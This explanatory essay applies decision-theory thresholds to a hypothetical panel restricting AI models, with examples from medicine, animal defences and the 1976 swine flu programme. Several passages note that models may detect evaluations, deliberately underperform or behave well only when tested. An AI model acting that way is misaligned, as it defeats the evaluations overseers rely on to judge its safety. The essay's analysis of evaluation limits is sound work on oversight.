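# Decision thresholds when a missed catastrophe costs far more than a false alarm

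## What is the standard rule for acting on a possible danger?

In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the standard rule is to take a precaution once the probability of danger passes a threshold, and to set that threshold lower the more harm a missed danger would do. For example, a radiologist looking at an unclear X-ray or a regulator reading a worrying test report has to decide whether to take a precaution or leave things as they are. The threshold depends on the harm because either decision can be a mistake, and the two mistakes are seldom equally harmful.

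The rule comes from 1950s work on electronic signals. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox with deriving the formula for the best threshold in 1954. Commercial weather forecasters adopted it in the 1970s, and Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, gave physicians a version for deciding whether to treat a patient. In principle, the same rule covers disasters, where overlooking a real danger may be millions of times worse than taking an unnecessary precaution.

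A scientific panel in the European Union now faces this kind of decision. The European Commission recruited the panel's 60 independent experts under the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and one of their core tasks is to alert the Commission's AI Office to systemic risks. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on topics that included incidents of loss of control of AI models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue a "qualified alert" by simple majority when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The alert allows the Commission to demand documents from the developer, run evaluations and request measures. The phrase "reason to suspect" doesn't specify a probability, but the threshold rule can be used to set one.

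Suppose a panel of this kind could settle a case by itself. A developer wants to release a new model, but a safety test for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, has produced a warning. The panel can restrict the model or allow its release.

### The terms

*Acting* means taking the precaution, which here is restricting the model and in other cases could be pausing or banning a whole technology. A *miss* occurs when the panel does not act on a dangerous model, and a *false alarm* occurs when it acts on a harmless one. The *cost ratio*, R, is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm, so R = 100 means the panel counts one miss as being as bad as a hundred false alarms.

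The *prior*, p, is the probability of danger before anyone sees the test result. It might come from experience with earlier models or from expert judgement. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the result is if the danger is real than if it is not. Swets and his co-authors illustrate it with pressure in the eye, a sign of glaucoma. In their drawing, a reading of 30 units is about twice as probable in a diseased eye as in a healthy one, so its likelihood ratio is about 2. A reading of 20 is about half as probable in a diseased eye, so its ratio is about 1/2.

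A test result with a likelihood ratio of 1 carries no information, and even a test with a high success rate can produce one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of a red-team campaign, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, that succeeds 90% of the time against both unsafe and safe models. Whether the campaign succeeds or fails, the panel learns nothing about whether the model is safe.

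### The rule and its justification

Let q stand for the probability of danger given everything the panel knows, including the test result, and let one false alarm cost 1. If the panel acts, it pays 1 only when there is no danger, so its expected cost is 1 − q. If it does not act, it pays R only when the danger is real, so its expected cost is qR. Acting is cheaper when qR is greater than 1 − q, which rearranges to:

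**Act when q > 1/(1 + R).**

The quantity on the right is the *threshold*. When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, R is 1 and the threshold is one half, so the panel acts if danger is more likely than not. When R is 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.99%.

The rule has a second form that starts from the prior. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger after a test result equal the odds before it, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Acting is cheaper once those odds exceed 1/R, which gives:

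**Act when the likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/(pR).**

The two forms always lead to the same decision. The second keeps the quality of the evidence on one side and the prior and the costs on the other, so a laboratory can report how strong its evidence is without judging how bad a miss would be. Forensic statisticians use the same condition, and *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) gives a short derivation, which also shows that multiplying every cost by the same factor changes no decision. Because only the ratio of the costs matters, the panel can set the cost of a false alarm at 1.

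Both forms assume that a correct decision causes no loss, which is rarely true. Restricting a dangerous model still deprives people of its benefits and may not prevent all of the harm. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) accounts for all four outcomes. The loss from a miss then has to be the extra loss compared with having acted, and the loss from a false alarm the extra loss compared with having rightly not acted.

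In their figures for lead-poisoning tests, a missed case cost $6,159 and a detected one $4,361, because treatment did not undo all the damage. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct all-clear $63. Dividing the cost of a miss by the cost of a false alarm gives a ratio of about 37. Dividing the extra cost of a miss over a detected case ($1,798) by the extra cost of a false alarm over a correct all-clear ($105) gives about 17, which doubles the threshold from 2.7% to 5.5%. If a precaution would do little to prevent the disaster, R is small however terrible the disaster is.

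### A worked example

In this invented example, the prior is 1%, so 100 of every 10,000 models that come before the panel are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, so it produces 90 correct warnings and 990 false ones.

After a warning, the probability of danger is 90 out of 1,080, or about 8.3%, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. After a clean result, the probability is 10 out of 8,920, or about 0.11%, and the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. With R = 100, the probability threshold is 0.99%, so the panel should restrict the model after a warning and release it after a clean result. The second form of the rule gives the same decisions, because only the warning's likelihood ratio exceeds the required 0.99/(0.01 × 100) = 0.99.

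The panel could also ignore the test and treat every model alike. The table compares the expected loss of each policy, where one unit is the loss from one false alarm.

| Policy | Misses per 10,000 models | False alarms per 10,000 models | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always act | 0 | 9,900 | 0.99 |
| Follow the test | 10 | 990 | 0.199 |

Following the test results in about a fifth of the expected loss of either fixed policy. The panel should be willing to run the test if doing so adds a loss of no more than 0.79 of a false alarm.

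Eleven of every twelve models that the panel restricts after a warning are harmless. This follows from the low prior, and at R = 100 these false alarms are worth accepting. The same thing happens in medicine. Swets and his co-authors report an estimate for HIV screening of a company's employees, about 0.3% of whom carry the virus. Even after positive results on both a screening test and a confirmatory test, the probability of infection was only 13%. They also cite a detector for explosives in luggage, with error rates of 5% in each direction, that would have produced an estimated 5 million false positives for every true one. They note that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly looked only at the share of real dangers caught, which doesn't show how many alarms are false.

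The test is useful only because its result can change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer built their advice to physicians on this point: if the disease is improbable enough, withhold treatment without testing; if it is probable enough, treat without testing; in between, test first. For the panel, with R = 100 and a test that costs nothing, the middle band runs from a prior of about 0.11% to one of about 8.3%. Below the band even a warning leaves the probability under the threshold, and above it even a clean result leaves the probability over. (These limits nearly repeat the two probabilities worked out earlier, because a prior of 1% happens to lie almost exactly on the threshold.)

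### Where the numbers would come from

A real panel would have trouble estimating each of these numbers. Kaur uses the same rates, 90% and 10%, and also makes clear that they are illustrative. To measure the first rate, testers need a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the rate at which their tests detect them. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, in which case the true rate is lower than the measured one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

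If the test actually catches only half of the dangerous models, a clean result leaves a 0.56% probability of danger. That is still under the threshold at R = 100, so the panel's decisions stay the same. However, the panel misses more dangerous models, and the expected loss from following the test triples from 0.199 to 0.599.

Kaur also applies the rule to the release of AI models, again treating a miss as a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds that a model is unsafe, a clean result must have a likelihood ratio of 1/100 or less before the rule permits release. Kaur then calculates how many test prompts, all answered harmlessly, it would take to tell an unsafe model from one that produces harm half as often. If the unsafe model produces harm on 1% of prompts, it takes 915. If it does so on 0.01%, it takes 92,097, far more than the 2,100 items in the largest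 of the eight public test suites Kaur reviewed.

The prior probability of a danger can matter as much as the test. Kaivanto and Steel apply a cost ratio of 400 for tuberculosis, published in 1971, to places with different rates of the disease. At 0.05%, the prevalence they use for the United States, a sign must be at least five times as probable in the sick as in the healthy to justify acting on it. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where prevalence was 0.87%, the required likelihood ratio is 0.28, so acting is justified even after a mildly reassuring result. With the fairly weak test they assume, the best cutoff flags 1.6% of healthy Americans and 78% of healthy people in Lusaka. They hold the cost ratio fixed across countries for comparison, though it would surely differ in practice.

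No test can measure R. The tuberculosis ratio came from asking physicians how they valued correct and mistaken diagnoses, taking into account factors that included their fee and their own self-esteem. Often nobody states a ratio, but a threshold implies one. Swets and his co-authors discuss a mammogram reader who calls for further examination at a 5% probability of cancer, and a more lenient one who does so at 2%. Under the rule, the first reader is treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up, and the second as 49 times as bad. In their example, the lenient reader finds 95 of every 100 cancers, compared with 80 for the stricter reader, but wrongly alarms 50 of every 100 healthy women, compared with 20.

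Kaivanto and Steel connect this to an older argument in philosophy. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis, because how sure they need to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave others to decide whether to accept a hypothesis. The European arrangement comes close to Jeffrey's proposal, since the experts raise the alert and the Commission decides on measures. But the experts still have to decide when suspicion is strong enough to report, and for that they need their own cost ratio. It is presumably higher than the Commission's, because a needless alert does much less harm than a needless restriction.

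The ratios used in medicine have been modest. In *A comparison of C/B ratios*, Cantor and colleagues (1999) reviewed the published studies and found ratios that correspond to values of R from 400 for tuberculosis screening down to about 0.4 for restoring decayed teeth, where a needless filling counted as worse than a missed cavity. R is much larger for an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a powerful AI system. If a miss means millions of deaths and a false alarm means a product reaches the market some months late, R can easily be a million or more. The threshold falls as R rises, so the panel would be acting on much smaller probabilities of danger.

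## What happens to the threshold as a missed catastrophe becomes costlier?

If R keeps rising, the panel will eventually refuse to release a model whatever the test result. We can find the R at which this happens using the same 1% prior and the same test, with its 90% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate.

After a warning, the odds of danger are 90 to 990, or 1 to 11. After a clean result, they are 10 to 8,910, or 1 to 891. Restricting the model has the lower expected loss once the odds exceed 1/R. When R is below 11, the panel never restricts the model, even after a warning. When R is between 11 and 891, it restricts the model only after a warning. Above 891, it restricts the model even after a clean result.

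The table gives each policy's expected loss per model, in units of one false alarm. The last column shows how much the test reduces that loss compared with the better of the two fixed policies, which is also the most the panel should pay to run it.

| R | Never act | Always act | Follow the test | Cheapest policy | Worth of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.104 | Never act | 0 |
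| 50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.149 | Follow the test | 0.351 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.199 | Follow the test | 0.791 |
| 500 | 5.00 | 0.99 | 0.599 | Follow the test | 0.391 |
| 891 | 8.91 | 0.99 | 0.990 | Tie | 0 |
| 10,000 | 100.00 | 0.99 | 10.099 | Always act | 0 |

The test is most useful when R is 99, because the threshold then equals the prior and a panel without a test would have no reason to prefer either decision. At R = 10,000, a panel that kept following the test would do about ten times worse than one that ignored it and withheld every model. For every 10,000 models tested, the panel following the test would release 10 dangerous ones, and each would be as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

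### The always-act ratio

The value 891 is an example of the always-act ratio, R*, beyond which even the most reassuring result does not stop the panel from acting. To find it for any test, start from the second form of the rule, under which the panel acts when the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − p)/(pR). Write Λ for the smallest likelihood ratio that any result of the test can have. If Λ itself exceeds (1 − p)/(pR), every other result does too. Solving for R gives:

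**R\* = (1 − p)/(p × Λ)**

Here p is 0.01 and Λ is 1/9, so R* = 99 × 9 = 891. Without a test, R* would be 99, because having no test is equivalent to having one whose only result has a likelihood ratio of 1. With the test, the panel will therefore release some models at values of R up to 891, rather than only up to 99.

Beyond R*, the test is worth nothing because every result leads to a restriction. Running it only adds its cost to the panel's expected loss.

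A large R leads to blanket prohibition only if the prior is also high enough. With the same test, R* is 81 for a prior of 10%, 8,991 for a prior of 0.1%, and about 9 million for a prior of one in a million. In each case the panel ignores a clean result once R times the prior odds of danger exceeds 9.

Weather forecasters measure the same limits for real forecasts with a score called relative economic value. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) defines it as 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that does no better than always or never taking protection. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single one-day forecast of unusually high or low values scores above 0 only for people whose threshold is above about 6%, or an R below about 16. An ensemble, a set of forecasts that together give a probability, scores above 0 down to a threshold of about 1%, or an R of about 100. Anyone for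 whom a miss is worse than that is better off taking protection every day.

Some medical decisions are already beyond R*. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that inferred treatment thresholds from the decisions participants in South Africa made about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For stable inpatients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the threshold was 79.6%, which implies that participants considered needless treatment worse than a missed case. For unstable inpatients it was 3.4%, or an R of about 28, and a negative test result no longer changed the decision when the prior was above 23%. For unstable patients who might have tuberculous meningitis, the threshold was 0%, so no test result could justify withholding treatment.

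### A score instead of a warning

The panel's behaviour changes abruptly at 11 and 891 because its test has only two results. Many evaluations produce a score instead, which makes the change gradual. Suppose that harmless models' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0, and dangerous models' scores follow one with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation, or spread, of 1.

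The likelihood ratio of a score x is the height of the dangerous curve at x divided by the height of the harmless one, which works out at e^(2x − 2). It is 1 at x = 1, midway between the two means. With a prior of 1%, the panel acts when this ratio exceeds 99/R. Taking logarithms gives:

**Act when x > 1 + ln(99/R)/2.**

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives the equivalent formula for people judging what they have seen. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best cutoff's distance from the midpoint between the means is the log prior odds divided by the gap between the means. Unequal costs shift the cutoff in the same way as unequal priors.

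| R | Cutoff score | Harmless models restricted | Dangerous models released | Worth of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90.3% | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 16.0% | 15.7% | 0.674 |
| 10,000 | −1.31 | 90.45% | 0.05% | 0.048 |
| 1,000,000 | −3.61 | 99.985% | 0.000001% | 0.00005 |

The cutoff falls with the logarithm of R. Multiplying R by ten lowers it by about 1.15 points, so raising R from 1 to 1,000,000 lowers it by about seven points. But nearly all harmless models score within that seven-point range, since a bell curve puts 99.7% of its cases within three standard deviations of the mean. At R = 100, the cutoff is about midway between the two groups. At R of about 730, it reaches the average harmless model's score, so the panel restricts half of the harmless models. At R = 1,000,000, the panel leaves only about one harmless model in 6,500 unrestricted.

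The panel never quite reaches blanket prohibition here, because it would always allow a model with a low enough score. In practice the difference is tiny. At R = 1,000,000, seeing the score saves the panel an average of 0.00005 times the cost of a false alarm per model. If a false alarm costs $100 million, the panel should pay no more than about $5,000 to see each score.

With a sharper test, the collapse happens at a higher R. If the mean score of dangerous models were 4 instead of 2, the panel would restrict half of the harmless models only once R reached about 295,000, and 62% of them at R = 1,000,000. *Removable Defects* (2026), which analyses when an automated system should escalate a case instead of acting on it, describes how the same detector slides "toward paranoia" as the stakes rise. The paper describes an escalation threshold that nobody can adjust to the stakes as a design fault.

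### When dangerous systems vary more than harmless ones

The collapse is complete at a finite R if the scores of dangerous models are more spread out than those of harmless ones. A lower score is always more reassuring when the spreads are equal, but when dangerous models have the wider spread, scores far below zero become suspicious again. Harmless models almost never score that low, while some dangerous models still do.

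If dangerous models have a spread of 1.5, the most reassuring score is −1.6, which has the lowest likelihood ratio of any score, about 0.135. Lower scores are less reassuring, and a score of −5 is 3.3 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. R* is therefore 99/0.135, or about 736, and the panel restricts every model when the cost ratio is above R*.

If s is the spread of scores for dangerous models, the smallest likelihood ratio is (1/s) × e^(−2/(s² − 1)). A spread of 1.25 puts R* at about 4,300, and a spread of 1.1 puts it at about 1.5 million. A small difference in spread therefore determines whether the panel ever releases a model when R is very large. The difference matters most at extreme scores, where testers have the fewest examples.

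Experiments on human perception give some reason to expect the wider spread. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that in these experiments the internal signal often varies more when a target is present than when it is absent. Scores on tests for dangerous abilities may or may not follow the same pattern. Kaur notes that language models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test, and a model that does this might well produce a suspiciously low score.

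### Why always acting can be correct

The expected loss from restricting every model is 1 − p, which never exceeds the loss from one false alarm, however large R becomes. The expected loss from releasing every model is pR, which grows without limit as R rises. A panel that always chooses the option with the lower expected loss will therefore eventually stop releasing models, unless its evidence can make catastrophe improbable enough for a given model to offset the increase in R.

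At R = 1,000,000, a clean result on the two-outcome test leaves a 1 in 892 probability of danger. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of about 1,120 false alarms, while restricting it has an expected cost of just under one. If the inputs are right, blanket prohibition is the correct decision. Anyone who finds this absurd has to dispute an input: the prior, R, the quality of the test, or the assumption that each false alarm costs the same no matter how many there have been.

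The inputs can be checked against past releases. A prior of 1% means that one model in a hundred is dangerous on average, and R counts the full loss each time the panel releases one. If developers had already released 500 comparable models without a disaster, these inputs would be hard to defend, because a 1% prior implies less than a 1% chance of 500 harmless models in a row. If dangerous models cause a disaster only occasionally, R has to be the average loss over all dangerous models, which may be far smaller than the loss from a disaster. Past releases are weaker evidence when the next model is more capable than any before it.

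Decision-makers often resist a low threshold. de Rooij and colleagues found that physicians said they would not treat suspected tuberculosis at probabilities below 20% to 50%, while calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at 2% to 3%. The physicians' thresholds correspond to R values of 1 to 4, and the calculated thresholds to values of about 32 to 49. One explanation is that physicians weigh a death caused by unnecessary treatment more heavily than a death from untreated disease. In a study in Rwanda, including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. The physicians may have been considering real consequences that the simpler calculation left out, or they may have been wrong about what was best for their patients.

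Automated systems can also end up always acting because they lack evidence, even if no one chose a high R. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) study software that must allow or block each input without consulting a human. Their method limits the share of allowed inputs that are harmful, then looks for the cutoff that allows the most inputs within that limit. If the data can't certify that any cutoff meets the limit, the system blocks everything.

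Messoudi and Mansar call a system that always blocks "practically useless", which is fair for a content filter, where a mistake has modest consequences. Cutoffs based on the models' own probabilities exceeded the permitted risk in roughly half of the settings they tested, compared with 7.8% for their statistical method.

### How much clean evidence justifies release

The second form of the rule also gives the number of harmless answers the panel needs before it can release a model. Kaur compares an unsafe model that produces harm on 1% of prompts with an acceptable one that does so on 0.5%. The probability of a harmless answer is 0.99 for the unsafe model and 0.995 for the acceptable one, so each harmless answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. One such answer is almost no evidence, but the ratios multiply. With even prior odds and R = 100, the combined ratio has to fall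 to 1/100, which takes 915 harmless answers in a row. The table shows Kaur's figures for R = 100, followed by results from the same formula for larger values of R.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | R = 100 | R = 10,000 | R = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 1,829 | 2,743 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 18,407 | 27,611 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 184,193 | 276,290 |

Raising R ten-thousandfold only triples the number of tests, because the number again grows with the logarithm of R. The harm rate has a much larger effect. If the harm is ten times rarer, the panel needs ten times as many tests. A very high cost ratio is therefore manageable when an unsafe model would often produce the harm in tests, but much harder to satisfy when the harm appears only in response to a few unusual prompts. Kaur uses 100,000 prompts as an illustrative limit on what a laboratory can run. For the rarest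 harm in the table, only the requirement at R = 100 falls within that limit.

Existing tests change the panel's threshold much less. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unsafe model produces harm on 1 in 1,000 of them, it has a 59% chance of completing the set without a failure. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio of that clean result as 0.77. With a prior of 1%, the result raises R* from 99 to only about 128.

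Of the several assumptions behind these figures, the most important for a catastrophe is which two models are compared. The first row counts a model that produces harm on 1 in 200 prompts as acceptable, but nobody would accept that rate if the harm were a pandemic. Comparing the unsafe model with one that never produces harm would halve the number of tests. The panel would still have to decide how rare a harm it needs to detect, and the number of tests required rises without limit as that rate falls.

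The tests must also be independent. Developers often generate prompts from a small number of templates, and a model that refuses one prompt from a template is likely to refuse the others. Kaur estimates that with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, the effective number of tests is about 29% of the number of prompts. The panel would then need roughly 3,100 prompts instead of 915.

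Repeating each prompt only a few times can also miss infrequent failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three attempts. But a prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in ten would still pass all three attempts 73% of the time.

The prompts also have to resemble those that real users will send. When Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test sets match deliberate attacks. Without some assumption linking the test prompts to real use, a test that finds no failures places no limit on the harm rate after release.

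Counting harmful answers also assumes that testers know which harms to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen so far. A developer can check the estimate after every session and stop testing when it is low enough, without weakening the statistical guarantee.

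The method needed an average of 3,045 records of real sessions with AI coding agents to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a new kind of failure was below 10%. When an AI judge did most of the checking, 896 verified labels were enough, but the number of sessions needed rose to 8,943. Most of these failures would be ordinary software faults, and a catastrophe would require a far stronger assurance than 10% per session.

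The guarantee also requires that the probability of an unseen failure only fall as testing continues. Li and colleagues point out that if this probability could change arbitrarily from one session to the next, we could learn nothing about the next session from past ones.

### Better tests and their limits

A test that better separates unsafe models from harmless ones can replace thousands of prompts. Kaur calculates that one red-team campaign with the panel's error rates, flagging 90% of unsafe models and 10% of harmless ones, gives as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts when the unsafe model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000. Each independent clean campaign divides the odds of danger by nine, so at a prior of 1%, five clean campaigns raise R* to about 5.8 million. The panel could then release a model even at R = 1,000,000. Of harmless models, 59% would pass all five campaigns.

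However, the campaigns have to be independent. For Kaur, this means starting each one with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the previous attempt. If an expert makes a hundred probes and adapts each one to the last answer, they count as a single trial.

At R = 1,000,000, a single test that wrongly flags 10% of harmless models could justify release only if it missed no more than about one dangerous model in 11,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 34,000 dangerous reference models and no misses, by the rule of thumb that zero failures in n trials puts the failure rate below about 3/n. *Removable Defects* similarly estimates that, for detectors that learn from data, the number of labelled fatal examples needed to certify a near-zero miss rate grows in direct proportion to the stakes.

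Repeated testing can't remove a weakness that all the tests share. If one dangerous model in a hundred can recognise every version of the test and behave well throughout, the combined likelihood ratio of the clean results can't fall below 1/100, however many the panel collects. At a prior of 1%, R* therefore can't exceed 9,900. A possible error in a theoretical argument for safety sets the same kind of limit, because checking the argument's conclusion more precisely doesn't make its assumptions more likely to be true.

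## When does it pay to act on weak signals?

Many of the body's defences, like a panel that restricts nearly every model, respond so often that they may look broken. Vomiting or panic does little harm compared with the poison or predator it protects against, and the body can seldom be sure that the danger is there. Randolph Nesse, a researcher in evolutionary medicine, argues that such defences should go off needlessly most of the time. He calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with an alarm that sounds for burnt toast so that it will also sound for a fire. He first set it out in a 1994 book with George Williams and developed it in papers of 2001 and 2005. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, a page on his website, he recalls that he could not at first believe his calculations.

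### The smoke detector principle

Nesse (2005), in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, considers an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. The noise is too loud for a mouse, but it may not be a lion. If fleeing gives complete protection, the impala should flee when:

**p(H) > CD/CH**

Here p(H) is the probability that the danger is present, CD is the cost of the defence, and CH is the cost of the harm if the animal does nothing.

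This is the threshold 1/(1 + R) in another form. Nesse's impala incurs CD when it flees, whether or not there is a lion, so a miss is worse than a justified flight by only CH − CD. R is therefore (CH − CD)/CD, and 1/(1 + R) equals CD/CH.

In Nesse's example, fleeing costs 300 kilocalories and an attack costs 300,000, so the threshold is 0.001 and R is 999. If the impala flees from 1,000 noises that only just reach the threshold, on average one will come from a predator and 999 from harmless animals. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses costs of 100 and 10,000 calories, which put the threshold at 0.01.

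Louder noises are more likely to be lions, so the share of needless flights is lower when we count all of them. Nesse (2005) calculates this share for signals that follow normal distributions two standard deviations apart, like the panel's scores. With a cost ratio of about 1,000 and a predator behind one noise in ten, the animal flees from 91% of harmless noises, and 89% of its flights are needless. If the distributions were four standard deviations apart, 65% of flights would be needless, which Nesse considers a small improvement. But by the same formula, the animal would then flee from only about 21% of harmless noises, so better hearing would prevent more than three quarters of its needless flights.

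The principle describes what natural selection should favour, and Nesse had few data to test it with. He reports finding no measurements, for any biological defence, of how much signals of danger overlap with harmless ones. The model also assumes that each needless flight uses 300 kilocalories, no matter how many came before it.

### The signal at Fort Dix

Public-health officials face a similar choice whenever a new disease appears. *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (Lipsitch, 2009) describes a trade-off between the small but nearly certain harm of intervening and an uncertain threat. In 1976 the US government decided to intervene against swine flu. Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed that decision from files and interviews in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), at the request of Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977.

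The signal came from Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey, where a recruit with flu died after an overnight hike. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in the dead man and three others. Experts believed a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity. By March, investigators had found thirteen cases, one of them fatal, and evidence that the virus had infected up to 500 recruits. They found no human-to-human transmission anywhere else in the world.

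The CDC's vaccination advisers met on 10 March. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody argued for a number at the meeting. Under the threshold rule, a 20% chance justifies acting if R is above 4, and a 2% chance if R is above 49.

The programme's budget was $135 million. If that was the cost of a false alarm, acting on a 2% chance of a pandemic was worthwhile only if a miss would cost at least $6.6 billion. If vaccination would have prevented 250,000 deaths in a pandemic on the scale of 1918, acting was worthwhile if preventing each death was worth more than about $26,000.

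But the advisers' estimates were for a pandemic of any severity, and few of them expected one as deadly as 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2% chance of spread and a 2% chance of such severity together make such a pandemic very unlikely. The combined probability is 1 in 2,500, which raises the break-even value to about $1.35 million per death prevented. Counting deaths from a milder pandemic would lower that figure, and counting side effects would raise it.

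Officials conflated the two probabilities as the advice moved up the government. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memorandum describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. After meeting Sencer, Health Secretary David Mathews told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year.

### Why the government acted

Sencer argued in his memorandum that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that he had to assume the probability was above zero, which was enough to act on if there was time. President Ford thought he should gamble on the side of caution.

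Acting on any probability above zero amounts to treating R as infinite. Nesse compares his own principle to Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile however unlikely it is that God exists. Mathews treated a miss this way because he thought no official could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low. A colleague had warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. So R for these officials included the blame they would face, which may be much larger or smaller than the harm to the public.

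One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because a vaccine took two weeks to give immunity, and in that time flu could spread through a city and travel by air to others. But making a vaccine and injecting it into 200 million people are separate precautions with different expenses and risks, so each should have its own threshold. Of the $134 million that Sencer first requested, $100 million was for the vaccine. Storing it would have saved at most about a quarter of the money, but it would have avoided side effects until there was a disease to prevent. Neustadt and Fineberg regard the failure to discuss criteria for stockpiling as a lost opportunity.

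The government also didn't lower its estimate when no further cases appeared. In July Ford asked whether anything had changed since March, and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg remark that "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown'", although most specialists thought the odds were dropping every week.

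If the officials had estimated the probability of a pandemic, they could have updated it as evidence came in. Suppose their estimate was 10%, and a virus about to cause a pandemic had an 80% chance of producing a detected case elsewhere by July. A virus that had died out would have produced none. The absence of cases then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which lowers the probability of a pandemic to about 2.2% and raises the cost ratio needed to justify acting from 9 to 45. Some experts feared that the virus was spreading without symptoms and would erupt in the next flu season. If they were right, the absence of cases was much weaker evidence against a pandemic.

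### The vaccine's side effect and the halt

Disputes over insurance delayed the first injections until 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died soon after receiving injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended vaccination, and they too were acting on a weak signal. A CDC official estimated that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some people were certain to die shortly after vaccination even if the vaccine was harmless. The likelihood ratio of the Pittsburgh deaths was therefore close to 1. Most of the states soon resumed vaccination. The CDC might have prevented the alarm by publishing its estimate in advance, but it had not done so.

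The next warning was better founded. In late November a Minnesota doctor reported a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, in a patient who had recently received the vaccine. More cases followed in several states, and on 16 December the government suspended the programme. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Only one swine flu case that autumn, in Missouri, had no direct link to pigs.

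By January the CDC's surveillance data indicated that vaccination had raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome about elevenfold, to around 1 in 105,000. The risk of death was about 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million people, those rates imply about 20 deaths and 380 cases, roughly 350 of them caused by the vaccine. In 1978, Neustadt and Fineberg described the side effect as still under investigation.

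Judged by deaths alone, the side effect would not have justified stopping if a severe pandemic was still plausible. Sencer's memorandum put the 1918 death rate at more than 400 per 100,000, or 1 in 250. If the vaccine gave complete protection, its 1 in 2 million risk of death was smaller than the risk it removed whenever the chance of a pandemic as deadly as 1918's exceeded 1 in 8,000. For a pandemic one tenth as deadly, the chance had to exceed 1 in 800. These thresholds do not account for the paralysis that patients survived or the programme's other harms and expenses.

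Officials stopped the vaccinations partly because they couldn't ask people to consent to a risk that nobody had measured. Cooper cited the public's safety, the government's credibility and good medical practice. In February 1977 Califano had to decide again whether to allow vaccination, after an outbreak of a different strain, A/Victoria, in a Miami nursing home. The only available vaccine against that strain also contained the swine flu vaccine. He released it for high-risk groups but kept the vaccine against swine flu alone suspended. The risk of paralysis from the combined vaccine was as uncertain as before, but the vaccine could now prevent a disease that people were catching.

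### When false alarms become more expensive

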